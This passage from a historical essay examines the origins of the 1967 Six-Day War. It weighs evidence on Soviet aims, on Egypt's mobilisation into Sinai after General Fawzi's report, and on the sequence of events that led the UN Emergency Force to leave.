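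The main evidence for the MiG-25 flights is a short online biography of a Soviet air force general, Aleksandr Vybornov. It credits him with two reconnaissance flights over Israel in a MiG-25 but does not date them to May 1967. They could have taken place in the early 1970s, when Soviet MiG-25s certainly flew from Egypt. After *Foxbats over Dimona* appeared, however, the Russian air force's chief spokesman confirmed in writing that Soviet pilots had flown MiG-25s over Dimona in May 1967. Daigle (2009) records this in a note to a review of the book, although he judges its case "highly circumstantial". The spokesman's statement came forty years after the event, and a flight log would be better evidence. Even if he was right, the flights would show that Moscow took a provocative risk to photograph the reactor, perhaps to help Egypt or to frighten Israel, but not that it had decided on war.

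### Can there be a plan without papers?

Nobody has produced a copy of the supposed Grechko-Amer plan or a Soviet order to provoke Israel. Ginor and Remez, who defend their reliance on participants' testimony, quote Semenov as saying that Soviet leaders often did not put their main decisions in writing.

Morris doubts that anyone could send bombers, ships and troops against another country without leaving extensive political and logistical paperwork. Daigle adds that documents from Soviet and East European archives have changed much of what historians thought about the Cold War, so it is too early to dismiss those archives.

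Some reviewers were more sympathetic. Daniel Pipes thought the theory plausible in *The Soviets' Six-Day War* (The New York Sun, 2007), though he reported that Oren had found no documents to support it. *Foxbats over Dimona* (2009), a review in *Middle East Quarterly*, called the argument persuasive. Morris's verdict, that Ginor and Remez may be right but have not proved it, seems the fairest. Papers that have come out since he wrote make the theory less likely.

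### Brezhnev's secret report

Brezhnev gave his report to the Central Committee behind closed doors on 20 June 1967, and Moscow sent copies only to trusted allies. Bar-Noi published the Polish copy, and Meining's *Breshnews Geheimrede zum Juni-Krieg 1967* (2003) quotes at length from a 63-page German copy. The Brezhnev entry in the Wilson Center's digital archive confirms that the German copy came from the archive of East Germany's ruling party, not from secret police files, as stated in an earlier summary.

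Brezhnev drew on minutes and diplomatic dispatches for the speech, according to the Wilson Center's *Brezhnev's Secret Six-Day War Speech*. Even Ginor, who relies on the speech more than anyone, says it has to be read as Brezhnev's defense of his own role. The two versions of the speech agree on the main events, but the German one is often clearer.

| Subject | Polish version, in English translation | German version, quoted by Meining |
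|---|---|---|
| The warning | Reports of a planned Israeli attack arrived in mid-May, and the Politburo decided to warn Egypt and Syria | The same |
| Removal of the UN force | Egypt's demand came "surprisingly"; Brezhnev mentions it straight after complaining of "ill-advised steps" | The demand was "completely unexpected", and Egypt had not consulted Moscow |
| Closure of the strait | Egypt did not tell Moscow beforehand | The same; Nasser also told the ambassador that Egypt would fight if Israel responded with war |
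| Destroying Israel | An awkward sentence that could mean Moscow shared this aim | Moscow did not share this aim |

Moscow accepted the removal of the UN force after it happened. Bar-Noi writes that Moscow consented to the removal, but if he means that it agreed in advance, the quoted passages do not support this. Brezhnev passed on, without disputing it, Amer's explanation that an Egyptian army facing Israel in the south would stop Israel from massing troops against Syria. Brezhnev was much more critical of the closure of the strait, which he said had "serious repercussions".

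### Two readings of the same speech

Bar-Noi reads the speech as evidence that Moscow miscalculated. In this account, Soviet leaders suspected that Israel would attack Syria and used the warning to get Nasser to move his army to the Israeli border. They thought Israel was too weak to fight on two fronts and would back down. Then Nasser closed the strait without asking them, and they lost control of a crisis they had helped to start.

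Ginor draws the opposite conclusion, that the warning was a deliberate move in a larger plan. She relies largely on Brezhnev's statement that the Politburo decided to send it. According to the Wilson Center's summary of her reasoning, given how the Soviet government worked, a Politburo resolution rules out an official blundering into the crisis on his own initiative. She also argues that Moscow expected Egypt to respond with military steps.

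She is right that the Politburo's decision matters, and Bar-Noi makes too little of it. Brezhnev gained nothing by admitting that the whole leadership was responsible for the warning, so he was probably telling the truth. But the Politburo could have been mistaken as easily as a single official. The resolution shows that Soviet leaders meant to warn Egypt, and probably that they wanted it to act, but not that they wanted Israel to attack.

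The rest of the speech is hard to reconcile with Ginor's theory. If Grechko and Amer had agreed in November 1966 that Egypt would expel the UN force and close the strait, neither step could have surprised Moscow. Brezhnev might have falsely claimed surprise to hide the plan from the Central Committee, and the claim was convenient for him after the defeat. But Parker's Soviet witnesses also said in 1990 that Moscow had been surprised, although they too had reasons to say so.

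In Brezhnev's account of the second night of the war, the Politburo members also sound as if they were looking for a way to help Egypt rather than deciding whether to call off an operation they had prepared. Amer had asked for a ceasefire by five in the morning, and the Politburo met at one o'clock to discuss how to save the Egyptian army. It concluded that it could not send enough tanks or aircraft in a few hours, and that many of the airfields where Soviet aircraft might have landed had been destroyed. Ginor can reply that the loss of those airfields was what ruined the plan.

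Ginor gives more weight to the events of 10 June, when Israeli troops were advancing in Syria. According to Brezhnev, Moscow ordered a missile cruiser, other warships and submarines to sail for the Syrian coast, and told Johnson that it might act alone, by military means if necessary. This confirms that the Soviet Union was prepared to threaten intervention and perhaps to carry it out. But by then, on the sixth day of the war, it was trying to save an ally from defeat, which is the limited purpose Kislov described.

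### What Badran heard in Moscow

The Egyptian records of Badran's visit are better evidence of what Moscow wanted, because they come from the other side and cover talks held before the war. Nasser sent Badran, his war minister, to Moscow from 25 to 28 May with a list of weapons to request. According to Elbahtimy, Badran's main instruction was to give the impression that Egypt had Soviet backing. Elbahtimy used Badran's own account, the Egyptian minutes and the testimony of others who were there.

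On the first evening, Grechko gave a dinner for the visitors. Over several rounds of vodka, Soviet generals told them this was the wrong time for a military confrontation with the West. The mood became tenser when Ahmed Hassan Elfiki, Egypt's deputy foreign minister, said his son was in the army and ready to die for his country. Badran felt he had to promise that Egypt would not stop or attack American ships in the strait.

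The next day the Soviet premier, Kosygin, asked where the Egyptian troops were, how close they were to the Israelis and what Egypt meant to do about the Gulf of Aqaba in the long term. He then told Badran that Egypt had won politically and militarily. The UN force had gone, and Egypt controlled the strait. "My view is that what you achieved is enough," he said. He asked what more Egypt wanted, and Badran answered, "Nothing."

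Kosygin advised Egypt to keep showing its strength but to consolidate its success through diplomacy. The Soviets were also slow to offer weapons. The Egyptians wanted newer anti-aircraft missiles, and Grechko annoyed them by saying that the type they already had was working well in Vietnam. Badran was so disappointed that he asked Cairo to press the Soviet ambassador. In the end Moscow agreed to bring forward some deliveries. According to Meining, arms planned for 1968 and 1969 would now arrive between June and September. Moscow would have been in more of a hurry if it had expected to be fighting beside Egypt within days.

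Semenov, who had warned the Egyptians about Israel's brigades less than two weeks before, then asked to see Elfiki alone. He begged the Egyptians not to start a war. He said that the Soviet Union was not ready for one and was no match for the United States, and he talked about hardships in his own life to make his point. His astonished listeners reported the conversation to Cairo.

Ginor's theory can explain why Moscow asked Egypt not to fire first, since the plan needed Israel to do that. It explains less well why Kosygin wanted Egypt to stop adding to the provocation, or why a senior diplomat privately admitted Soviet weakness. Brezhnev also said that Badran had offered a compromise over shipping in the gulf, which could have removed Israel's main reason to fight. Meanwhile, Moscow warned Israel in a message to Eshkol on 26 May and again on 2 June, when Gromyko told the Israeli ambassador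 that Israel would bear full responsibility if it started a war. These warnings could have been for show, but it would have been odd to discourage the attack that the plan required.

### Grechko's farewell

As the Egyptians were leaving, Grechko noticed their disappointment. He told Badran not to worry about the Americans and said the Soviets were not far away and could come to Egypt's aid.

After three days of caution, those were the words an Egyptian minister would most want to report to Cairo. The journalist Mohamed Heikal, who was close to Nasser, later wrote that Egypt's ambassador in Moscow, Mourad Ghaleb, remarked to Grechko on how reassuring he had been. Grechko laughed and said that he had only wanted to give Badran "one for the road". Heikal may have embellished the story, but the joke fits the occasion. Grechko may have meant to cheer up a guest, or to say that Moscow would keep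 the Americans out of a war, but Badran could have heard a promise to help Egypt against Israel.

On 29 May, the day after Badran's return, Nasser told the Egyptian National Assembly that Kosygin had sent him a message through Badran saying that the Soviet Union stood with Egypt in this battle and would not let any country intervene until things were as they had been before 1956. The excerpts from the minutes that Elbahtimy published contain no such promise. Badran may have exaggerated, or Nasser may have done so deliberately to deter Israel and the United States. Nasser had sent Badran to create an impression of Soviet support, so he had good reason to play up whatever Badran brought back.

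### Were the Soviet leaders divided?

Some scholars attribute the mixture of caution and encouragement to a struggle within the Soviet leadership. In the version Bar-Noi describes, Kosygin, Podgorny and Gromyko wanted to avoid war, while Brezhnev and Grechko pushed for it to strengthen their position at home. Khrushchev's memoirs and some recollections by Soviet officers also suggest that the military wanted to fight. But Khrushchev had been out of power since 1964, so he could only have been relying on hearsay or guessing.

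Grechko did talk aggressively. A former cadet recalled that in late May his class was read a statement in which Grechko said the revolution's fiftieth year would be the last of Israel's existence. Nikolai Yegorychev, then the Moscow party chief, described him as a rough old soldier. Akopov remembered that Soviet officers, unlike the diplomats, thought the Egyptian army could take territory from Israel.

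That disagreement was about how strong Egypt was, and not necessarily about whether to start a war. The generals at Grechko's dinner were as anxious as Kosygin was the next day. Elbahtimy therefore doubts Oren's suggestion that Kosygin and the military were divided over supporting Egypt. Pyrlin also said that Grechko could not have ordered an attack without a Politburo decision. The evidence for two rival policies is mostly Grechko's temperament and a few friendly words at a departure.

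### An official who spoke of a "grand design"

In a CIA cable from June 1967 that Parker reproduces, a "medium-level" Soviet official said the Soviets had hoped to involve the United States, perhaps even militarily, in a long war in the Middle East, and to see it suffer political defeats for siding with Israel. He said the "grand design" had failed because the Arabs collapsed so quickly. The cable is the only contemporary document in which a Soviet official says that Moscow had planned something like this.

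Apart from the doubts about how much the official could know, the contents of the cable are hard to believe. He wanted American forces to become involved, but two weeks earlier Soviet generals had worried that they would. He also predicted that disillusioned Egyptians would probably soon assassinate Nasser, who stayed in power until he died of a heart attack in 1970. The official may have been giving his own clever explanation of a humiliating week. The cable does suggest that some Soviet officials liked the idea of giving the Americans a second Vietnam, but it doesn't show that they acted on it.

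### Tension without war

The CIA study of 1970 distinguishes between wanting tension and wanting war, which much of the argument about Soviet aims treats as the same thing. It argues that Moscow thought a high level of Arab-Israeli tension increased its influence, because frightened Arab governments needed Soviet weapons and protection. A war could destroy that influence, because Egypt might lose, as it did, or the Soviet Union might have to choose between abandoning its allies and fighting the United States.

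The evidence fits a Soviet wish for tension much better than a wish for war. Soviet leaders alarmed Egypt, backed it in public and did not object when its army entered Sinai. Within a few days of the strait's closure, when war had become likely, they urged Egypt, Syria and Israel to be cautious. Brezhnev's report, the Egyptian minutes and the CIA study all describe this change, and they come from three governments with different interests.

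According to the CIA study, Moscow made only half-hearted attempts to restrain Syria before the war, and when it lost control of events it was reluctant to use up its influence on restraining Nasser. Moscow also seems to have misjudged what avoiding war required. When Kosygin told Badran that Egypt had achieved enough, he included control of the strait among its achievements. He was advising Egypt to avoid a war while keeping the blockade that Israel had long said it would fight to prevent.

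## Why did Egypt send its army into Sinai and keep it there?

Egypt mobilised before checking the Soviet report. On 14 May 1967, the day after the warning, Amer put the armed forces on full alert, and General Fawzi, the chief of staff, left for Damascus. Fawzi returned on the 15th and told Amer that he had found no Israeli build-up, but troops kept moving into Sinai. Fear for Syria is enough to explain the first order, but it explains less well why the army stayed. Nasser also had to consider his standing among Arabs, could not easily control Amer, his commander-in-chief, and had a chance to recover what Egypt had lost in 1956.

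### The decision and the battle order

Nasser and Amer took their secrets to the grave, as Parker puts it, so historians have to reconstruct the decision to mobilise from what the two men did next. *The Heikal Papers* (Aboul-Enein 2005), a review of two books by Nasser's confidant Mohamed Heikal, dates the decision to 13 May. Nasser said on 22 May that Egypt had taken "our measures" on the 14th, discussed the matter and contacted the Syrians. Both dates fit a decision made overnight. On either date, Egypt chose to mobilise before any Egyptian officer had gone to look at the border.

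By Aboul-Enein's account, Nasser intended a *muzahara*, or demonstration of military force. Amer's Battle Order No. 1 of 14 May does not make clear whether the troops were going to Sinai to defend it, to frighten Israel or to attack. In the Jewish Virtual Library's text, the armed forces were to mobilise and to go on full alert for war from 14.30, and units named in the existing operation plans were to move to their assembly areas. All forces were then to be ready for their "battle assignment" on the Israeli front, "according to developments in the situation". The version that Radio Cairo broadcast, translated in COJS's *May 14, 1967 The Six-Day War*, has the even vaguer "any combat tasks".

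Amer justified the order by citing the alleged troop concentrations and the public threats of Eshkol and Rabin, which he called an undisguised provocation. He then announced that Egypt would intervene immediately "in case of any aggressive action" by Israel against Syria.

That promise went further than Egypt's defence pact with Syria, which reportedly left Egypt free to stay out of the fighting if an attack on Syria was limited. Nasser had relied on this limit in April, when he did nothing about the air battle over Damascus. Now an ordinary reprisal raid could oblige Egypt to fight, and a few guerrillas with a mine could provoke one. Nasser said he had told the Syrians much the same on 14 May, that if Israel attacked them Egypt would join the battle "from the first minute". He may have thought a promise with no exceptions would deter Israel better. But it also gave Syria more influence over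 whether Egypt went to war, and he had spent years trying to avoid giving Syria that influence.

### Through the middle of Cairo

Egypt moved its troops openly. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nasser Places All Egyptian Forces on Alert* relayed reports of long columns of combat troops and artillery moving through Cairo. The newspaper *Al-Ahram*, which reflected official views, wrote that Egypt was preparing to strike Israel from the south to help Syria repel an attack. The American embassy went on standby alert.

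Nasser sent his army into Sinai openly, which is a clue to what he wanted. In a passage quoted in Glickman's *This Time, the Loser Writes History* (2017), Oren argues that if Egypt had planned to attack at once, it would have moved into Sinai as quietly as possible. In Oren's view, marching in the open could tell Israel that Nasser had no aggressive designs but would not tolerate an attack on Syria. Glickman thinks this reading is too generous to Nasser. Still, the show of force had an audience in the Arab capitals as well as in Israel.

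The army's quick deployment shows that its staff had plans to use, but it is weak evidence that Egypt's leaders had been hoping for a chance to use them. The battle order refers to operation plans, which armies prepare for many emergencies, and Egypt had moved troops into Sinai in a similar crisis in 1960. Parker recalls that the army's speed and apparent efficiency nevertheless persuaded some observers that Nasser and Amer had planned their reaction and were waiting for an occasion.

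### Fawzi in Damascus

Nasser said he had sent General Fawzi to Syria "to coordinate matters". Fawzi met the defence minister, Hafez al-Assad, later Syria's president, and the chief of staff, Ahmed Sweidani. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, they reportedly discussed joint blows against Israel and what kind of cooperation different events would call for. Karsh (2017) writes in *An Inevitable Conflict* that Fawzi also went to see the military situation for himself.

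He found no trace of Israeli troop concentrations on the border and no troop movements in northern Israel. Histories that draw on his memoir add that he studied air photographs the Syrians took on 12 and 13 May, which showed Israeli troops in their usual positions. The Syrian army was also not on the alert he would have expected.

Fawzi had only about a day, and he depended on what the Syrians could show him. But they badly wanted Egypt's support, so they had good reason to show him their best evidence. If they showed him any of the reports of Israeli troop concentrations that Syrian intelligence was compiling that spring, the reports did not convince him.

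Back in Cairo on 15 May, Fawzi gave Amer his findings. "I did not note any reaction from him," Fawzi wrote in his memoir, which Parker quotes. From that moment, he said, he began to believe that the Israeli concentrations were not "the only or the chief reason" for the hurried mobilisation.

### How much can the memoir prove?

Fawzi published his memoir in 1984, seventeen years after the defeat. Amer had died in September 1967 and could not dispute it. Fawzi had also succeeded Amer as commander-in-chief, so he had reason to say that he had seen the truth and Amer had ignored it.

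Fawzi's factual report is the more reliable part of his account. It matches American information and the UN observers' finding of 19 May. It also does him little credit, because he kept helping to run the mobilisation after he had just found that the stated reason for it was untrue.

His inference about motives is much weaker. Amer may have said nothing because he already knew, because he trusted the Soviets more, or because he thought the army in Sinai was useful regardless of what Fawzi had seen. He may also have tended to disregard what his officers told him. Parker cites an Egyptian officer's recollection that the director of plans and operations reported in December 1966 that Egypt would not be ready to confront Israel while a third of its forces were in Yemen. Amer received that report too, and apparently did not act on it.

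Later writers have made Fawzi's inference sound broader than it was. In Parker's translation, Fawzi said that the concentrations were not the chief reason "from his point of view", meaning Amer's. Karsh quotes the same sentence with an ellipsis in place of those words, and uses it in an argument about Nasser. Karsh adds that Nasser "must have realized" there was no imminent threat to Syria, which is a reasonable guess. Glickman, citing Karsh, states as fact that Nasser realised it in less than a day.

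Nasser probably knew what Fawzi had found, though no account describes Fawzi telling him. Parker mentions only a report to Amer. Aboul-Enein writes that Nasser himself had sent Fawzi and trusted Soviet intelligence despite the result, which implies that he knew.

Karsh adds that Egyptian military intelligence agreed with Fawzi. But Nasser claimed in his resignation broadcast of 9 June that Egypt's own intelligence had corroborated the Soviet report. Egypt had more than one intelligence service, so both statements could be true. Nasser may also have chosen the version that made his decision easier to defend.

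### What Fawzi's report should have changed

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a report like Fawzi's should matter. Suppose that on 14 May an Egyptian leader thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an Israeli invasion of Syria is coming, and he sends an inspector. If an invasion is coming, the inspector has a 20 per cent chance of finding nothing, because troops can hide or arrive late. If no invasion is coming, he has a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing and a 5 per cent chance of mistaking something harmless for a build-up.

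In a hundred such situations, an invasion would be coming in 60, and the inspector would find nothing in 12 of those. No invasion would be coming in the other 40, and he would find nothing in 38 of these. He would therefore find nothing in 50 cases, and an invasion would be coming in 12 of them. After a negative report, the leader should think the chance of an invasion is 12 in 50, or 24 per cent.

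This method of revising a belief is called Bayesian updating, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. The result depends on how much more likely the evidence is in one case than in the other. The table applies the method to other evidence, again with invented numbers. The second row starts from 24 per cent, and all the others start from 60.

| Evidence | Chance of it if an invasion is coming | Chance of it if not | Belief afterwards |
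|---|---|---|---|
| One inspection finds nothing | 20% | 95% | 24% |
| A second, independent inspection also finds nothing | 20% | 95% | 6% |
| One inspection finds nothing, but may have come too early | 60% | 95% | 49% |
| Israel denies the report | 99% | 100% | 60% |

Egypt had fair reason to distrust the Israeli and American denials, but not Fawzi's report, since he was Egypt's own chief of staff and had nothing to gain by misleading Amer. A better reason to doubt his report was that he had gone early enough that Israel could still have called up its reserves before the 17th.

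New warnings may also have offset Fawzi's report. According to Aboul-Enein, Egypt's ambassador in Damascus sent an urgent cable that week predicting an Israeli attack between 22 and 26 May. If the cable reached Cairo after Fawzi returned, it could have made an attack seem more likely again. But if the ambassador was repeating what Syrian officials had told him, it added little to what Egypt had already heard. The 1970 CIA study concluded that Nasser apparently believed the Soviet report, and suggested that the April air strikes and Eshkol's warning of 12 May had made him more willing to believe it.

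### Keeping the army there as a deterrent

A leader can accept that an attack has become less likely and still keep his army in place. Suppose the army's presence in Sinai would prevent an attack on Syria, and count the money and trouble of keeping it there as one unit. Staying is worthwhile for Egypt if the chance of an attack, multiplied by the harm it would do Egypt in the same units, is more than one. If the chance is 60 per cent, the harm has to be at least 1.7 times the burden of staying. At 24 per cent it has to be about 4.2 times the burden, and at 6 per cent about 16 times.

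Nasser could easily have thought that failing an ally in front of the whole Arab world was five times as bad as keeping troops in the desert for a few weeks. Israel was also publicly threatening Syria with a smaller strike, which would not require massing brigades. On this view, Fawzi's report removed Egypt's stated reason for the deployment, but the deployment was still useful in large part. The British journalist Patrick Seale, whom Glickman quotes, thought Nasser's strategy was "to frighten Israel into prudence" while making clear that he would not fire first. By Aboul-Enein's account, Nasser also advised the Syrian president not to escalate or strike first, which is consistent with wanting deterrence without a war.

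The calculation leaves out the risk that the army in Sinai would itself cause a war. Israel could not know that Egypt meant only to deter it, an aim not stated in the battle order. The deployment could do Egypt more harm as Israel mobilised in response. If deterrence had been Nasser's only aim, he would have had a reason to stop reinforcing the army once Israel noticed the deployment, which it had by the night of 15 May.

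### The taunts of other Arab governments

Nasser also had to deter his Arab critics. The CIA study records that Arab states criticised Egypt for its silence after the air battle of 7 April and a second fierce exchange of fire five days later. Syria wanted Nasser to prove the value of their defence pact. Jordan accused him of using the UN force in Sinai (UNEF) as a shield, and King Hussein mocked him for, in Karsh's words, "hiding behind UNEF's apron". The CIA thought an unusually violent speech Nasser gave against the United States on 2 May may have been partly a response to such criticism.

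The American historian Ernest Dawn argued soon after the war that Nasser had to do something spectacular or lose the contest for leadership of the Arabs. The conservative monarchies, he wrote, would have "wasted no time in pointing to the hero's feet of clay". Charles Yost, Johnson's special envoy to the region during the crisis, made a similar case.

Nasser's speech of 22 May supports them, because in it he was answering Jordan and Saudi Arabia as well as Israel. He told his airmen that, according to commentaries, Israel believed Egypt could not move because it was "bogged down in Yemen", and he insisted that Egypt could do its duty in both places. He complained that "reaction", his word for the monarchies, cast doubt on everything, and he refused to coordinate his plans with them because, he said, that would mean giving the plans to Israel.

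This pressure helps to explain why Fawzi's report made little difference. Nasser's critics were accusing him of cowardice, and he could not rebut them by pointing out that there were no Israeli brigades in Galilee. If he had brought the army home on 16 May with the UN force still in place, Hussein could have repeated the taunt the next day. Parker describes Nasser as both the leader and the prisoner of Arab public opinion, which he did not ultimately control.

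Karsh goes further and argues that Nasser kept escalating after the move into Sinai had restored his prestige, because the crisis itself was good for him. He also argues that Arab rejection of Israel's existence made another war inevitable. The argument about prestige is plausible. But Nasser rejected Israel just as firmly in 1960, when he brought his army back from Sinai and claimed a victory, so this rejection alone cannot explain why he kept escalating in 1967.

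### Nasser and Amer

Amer, who received Fawzi's report, owed his position to politics. He had risen from major to field marshal, although Aboul-Enein calls him an incompetent military leader. According to the BBC's *1967 war*, his most important task was to keep the army loyal by stamping out plots and keeping the officers happy, and he did it very well. Fighting ability mattered much less, and his success in keeping the army loyal made him hard to remove. The BBC says Nasser could not replace him with a better soldier.

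On 9 June, with Israeli troops at the Suez Canal, Nasser told Heikal that he should have dismissed Amer after Syria left the union with Egypt in 1961. He blamed Amer for running Syria as a private fiefdom and treating its people as second-class citizens. Fawzi's memoir, as Fadwa Helmi (2017) summarises it for the Arabic site Noon Post, describes a power struggle between Nasser's and Amer's followers that peaked in the years before the war. The struggle ended with Amer confirmed as commander-in-chief, in charge of training and planning. Fawzi wrote that the army had no serious training for a decisive battle during those four years.

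Parker asks whether Amer alone wanted a confrontation or Nasser wanted one too. Amer had a possible motive, since a success in Sinai might have made up for his failures in 1956 and 1961. But there is no evidence that he forced the mobilisation on Nasser, who publicly defended it as his own policy. After the defeat, Nasser's supporters found it convenient to blame Amer, who was by then dead. Nasser himself told people that Amer had misled him about the state of the armed forces.

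Nasser's relationship with Amer probably mattered more for what information reached Nasser and what he could do with it. Fawzi reported to Amer, so a warning that Amer ignored might reach the president late or without much force. To reverse the mobilisation, Nasser would have had to overrule Amer, the one colleague whose hold on the army he could not match. He was still treating Amer as a partner on 9 June. His first plan, worked out with Amer, was to hand the presidency to Badran, the war minister.

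### An occasion to use

Fawzi gives the most direct evidence that Egypt wanted more than to protect Syria. He wrote that before 1967 both Nasser and Amer had told him they wanted to use any international or regional situation that would let them get rid of the UN force. He said the chance came when Egypt declared itself ready to fight if Israel attacked Syria. This passage is stronger evidence than his remark about Amer's silence, because he was recalling what both leaders had told him and because it puts some of the responsibility on Nasser, who had promoted Fawzi.

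Nasser's own statements conflict. On 22 May he denied having had a plan before the 13th and said that "the sequence of events determined the plan". Four days later he told Arab trade unionists that the leadership of his party, the Arab Socialist Union, had authorised him to carry out a plan at the right time, and that the right time came when Israel threatened Syria. He had good reason to present himself on the 22nd as responding to a threat and on the 26th, with popular support, as having foreseen everything. The two statements are easier to reconcile if he had long had an aim, and perhaps permission to pursue it, but no timetable.

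On 28 May the American embassy in Cairo suggested in a telegram that Egypt might have been preparing since the previous summer, and had decided to act some time after February, when it gave up asking Washington for wheat. Parker calls the telegram informed speculation. An article published by BICOM, a British organisation that promotes understanding of Israel, argues that Nasser mobilised partly to get back at the United States for refusing the economic help he needed after years of spending on Yemen. Heikal's books confirm that Nasser took the loss of American wheat as economic warfare and as a personal attack. That anger would have made him less inclined to listen to Washington, but it does not explain why he moved on 14 May, months after the wheat stopped but only a day after the Soviet warning arrived.

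Parker thought it equally plausible that Nasser and Amer had no such purpose. They believed the Soviet report, reacted in their usual way, and then, encouraged by public acclaim, went much further than they had intended. Parker associates this version with the historian L. Carl Brown. It fits the haste of the first night and the vagueness of the battle order, but it fits less well with Amer's indifference on the 15th, unless he no longer thought the question important. Nasser may also have sent the army on the 14th to protect Syria and begun to see by the 16th what else he could gain from it.

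### The chance to stop

Parker and Karsh both point out that Egypt could have declared success on 15 or 16 May and withdrawn its army. Israel could hardly have disproved the claim, since its denials would have sounded like excuses. Because Egypt passed up the chance, Parker suspects someone in Cairo wanted a confrontation.

If Nasser still believed the Soviet warning, he could not safely announce on 16 May that the danger had passed. The Soviets had predicted an attack from 17 May onwards, and an Israeli raid the next day would have humiliated him. He could have stopped that early only if he had accepted Fawzi's report. His failure to stop is therefore as consistent with an honest fear of attack as with a wish for confrontation.

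But Nasser had an option between withdrawing and escalating. He could have kept the army where it was, left the UN force alone and waited until 22 May. By then the five-day period the Soviets had given for the invasion would have passed without one, and his claim to have saved Syria would have been stronger than it was on the 16th. If his purpose was deterrence, he had little to lose by waiting, because the army was already in Sinai and Israel knew it. Waiting would not, however, have answered the taunt that he was hiding behind the UN. His unwillingness to wait even a week is better evidence of a wider aim than his failure to withdraw at once.

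He had about a day and a half after Fawzi's return to halt the army. At 10 p.m. on 16 May, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, an Egyptian brigadier in Gaza handed General Rikhye, the UN commander, a letter from Fawzi asking him to withdraw his men from the border posts.

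## How did the UN force come to leave Sinai?

The UN force left because Egypt withdrew its consent on 18 May 1967 and U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, agreed about seven hours later. Egypt's first demand, in General Fawzi's letter of 16 May, was vaguer and probably smaller. U Thant replied that he would treat even a partial withdrawal as a complete one, and some Egyptians have since argued that this pushed Nasser further than he meant to go. The UN documents give this argument some support over Gaza, but much less over Sharm el-Sheikh, which an Egyptian officer is recorded as demanding on the first night.

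### The letter and U Thant's answer

In the letter, Fawzi told Rikhye that Egypt's forces were already concentrated in Sinai and ready to act if Israel attacked any Arab country. For the safety of the UN troops in observation posts "along our borders", he asked Rikhye to "withdraw all these troops immediately". He did not mention Gaza, Sharm el-Sheikh or ending the UN mission.

When Brigadier Eiz-El-Din Mokhtar delivered the letter, he also told Rikhye that Egyptian forces had to control Sharm el-Sheikh and El Sabha, a post in Sinai, that night, and that a refusal might lead to a clash, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967). Rikhye replied that only the Secretary-General could order him to move his men.

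In New York, U Thant called in the Egyptian ambassador, al-Quni, who knew nothing about the letter. U Thant told him that Egypt was entitled to withdraw its consent to the force, but that the government had to send the request to the Secretary-General, because the force operated under an agreement between Nasser and U Thant's predecessor, Dag Hammarskjöld. If it did, he would order the whole force out. He would not accept a temporary withdrawal from all or part of the line, because the force was there to prevent fighting and could not "stand aside" to let the two sides resume it.

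### From 16 to 19 May, hour by hour

Most of the times below come from U Thant's report of 26 June, converted to local time. Gaza was six hours ahead of New York.

| Gaza time | New York time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May, 22.00 | 16.00 | Mokhtar hands Rikhye the letter. |
| 23.30 | 17.30 | U Thant receives Rikhye's cable. |
| 17 May, 00.45 | 16 May, 18.45 | U Thant gives al-Quni his answer. |
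| 10.00 | 17 May, 04.00 | Rikhye reports thirty Egyptian soldiers at El Sabha. |
| 12.30 | 06.30 | He reports that they have occupied the UN post there and that two UN camps are now behind Egyptian positions. |
| 14.00 | 08.00 | Fawzi asks for the Yugoslav UN troops to leave Sinai within 24 hours, and Sharm el-Sheikh within "forty-eight hours or so". |
| 23.50 | 17.50 | U Thant gives al-Quni two written notes. |
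| 18 May, 13.00 | 18 May, 07.00 | Egyptian soldiers force UN sentries out of their post near El Kuntilla. |
| 14.10 | 08.10 | Egyptian officers demand the UN camp at Sharm el-Sheikh and want an answer in fifteen minutes. |
| 14.20 | 08.20 | Egyptian soldiers take the post at El Amr. |
| 16.30 | 10.30 | Two Egyptian artillery shells burst between UN camps. |
| 18.00 | 12.00 | Al-Quni delivers the formal request for the force to leave. |
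| 23.00 | 17.00 | U Thant meets the force's Advisory Committee. |
| 19 May, 01.00 | about 19.00 | U Thant agrees to the request. |
| 04.30 | 22.30 | He cables Rikhye the order to withdraw. |

In one of the notes of 17 May, U Thant warned that he would have to remove the force if Egyptian troops kept to their orders. He added that "fully reliable reports" from UNTSO showed no recent troop movements or concentrations along any of the lines that should cause undue concern. Egypt's ambassador therefore had a written UN denial of the Soviet story about eighteen hours before he delivered the formal request.

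The Egyptian government had already made its decision. On 18 May, before the request reached U Thant, Riad, the foreign minister, summoned the representatives of the countries with troops in the force and told them that it had to leave at once. U Thant told al-Quni that he meant to appeal to Nasser to reconsider. Riad telephoned to advise against it, saying that Egypt would sternly rebuff any appeal.

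Sources date the request to 16, 17 or 18 May, partly because Egypt asked more than once. The State Department historians give the 17th. JTA's *U.N. Head Considers Arab Israel Situation Potentially Grave Cancels European Trip* reports that U Thant announced, apparently on the same day, that the UN had received a request for the force's immediate withdrawal. He must have meant the Egyptian army's demands. In his report of 26 May, he called Fawzi's letter "cryptic" and said that the message of the 18th was the only request he had received from the Egyptian government.

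U Thant's reply is sometimes dated to 19 May, as in the introduction to a reprint of his June report, *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1967). He sent it from New York on the evening of 18 May, when it was already the 19th in Egypt, and his orders made the 19th the first day of the withdrawal.

### Did Egypt want only a partial withdrawal?

Riad later wrote that Fawzi's letter was meant to remove the UN troops from the border with Israel but leave those in Gaza and at Sharm el-Sheikh where they were. Franco (2025), in *Falling from Grace*, a doctoral thesis on the UN and the Arab-Israeli conflict, accepts Riad's account and argues that U Thant inadvertently forced Egypt to escalate. According to some histories, Nasser wanted to change "withdraw" to "redeploy" in the English text, but Amer told him the letter was already on its way.

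The record supports Riad on Gaza. Fawzi wrote of "our borders", and Egypt governed Gaza but it was not Egyptian territory. Fawzi's demands of 17 May covered the Yugoslav troops in Sinai and the post at Sharm el-Sheikh. The first demand in U Thant's chronology that covered Gaza was Riad's, on 18 May.

Riad's account conflicts with what Mokhtar told Rikhye about Sharm el-Sheikh. There is some reason to doubt that Mokhtar demanded the post. In his report of 18 May, U Thant quoted the letter but not Mokhtar's spoken demand, which he described only in June, when he was defending himself. Fawzi's own demand for the post came about thirteen hours after U Thant's answer, so Egypt could have added Sharm el-Sheikh in response. But Mokhtar reportedly named El Sabha and Sharm el-Sheikh together, and Egyptian soldiers were at El Sabha the next morning. Mokhtar probably did make the demand, though he may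 have been following Amer's wishes rather than Nasser's.

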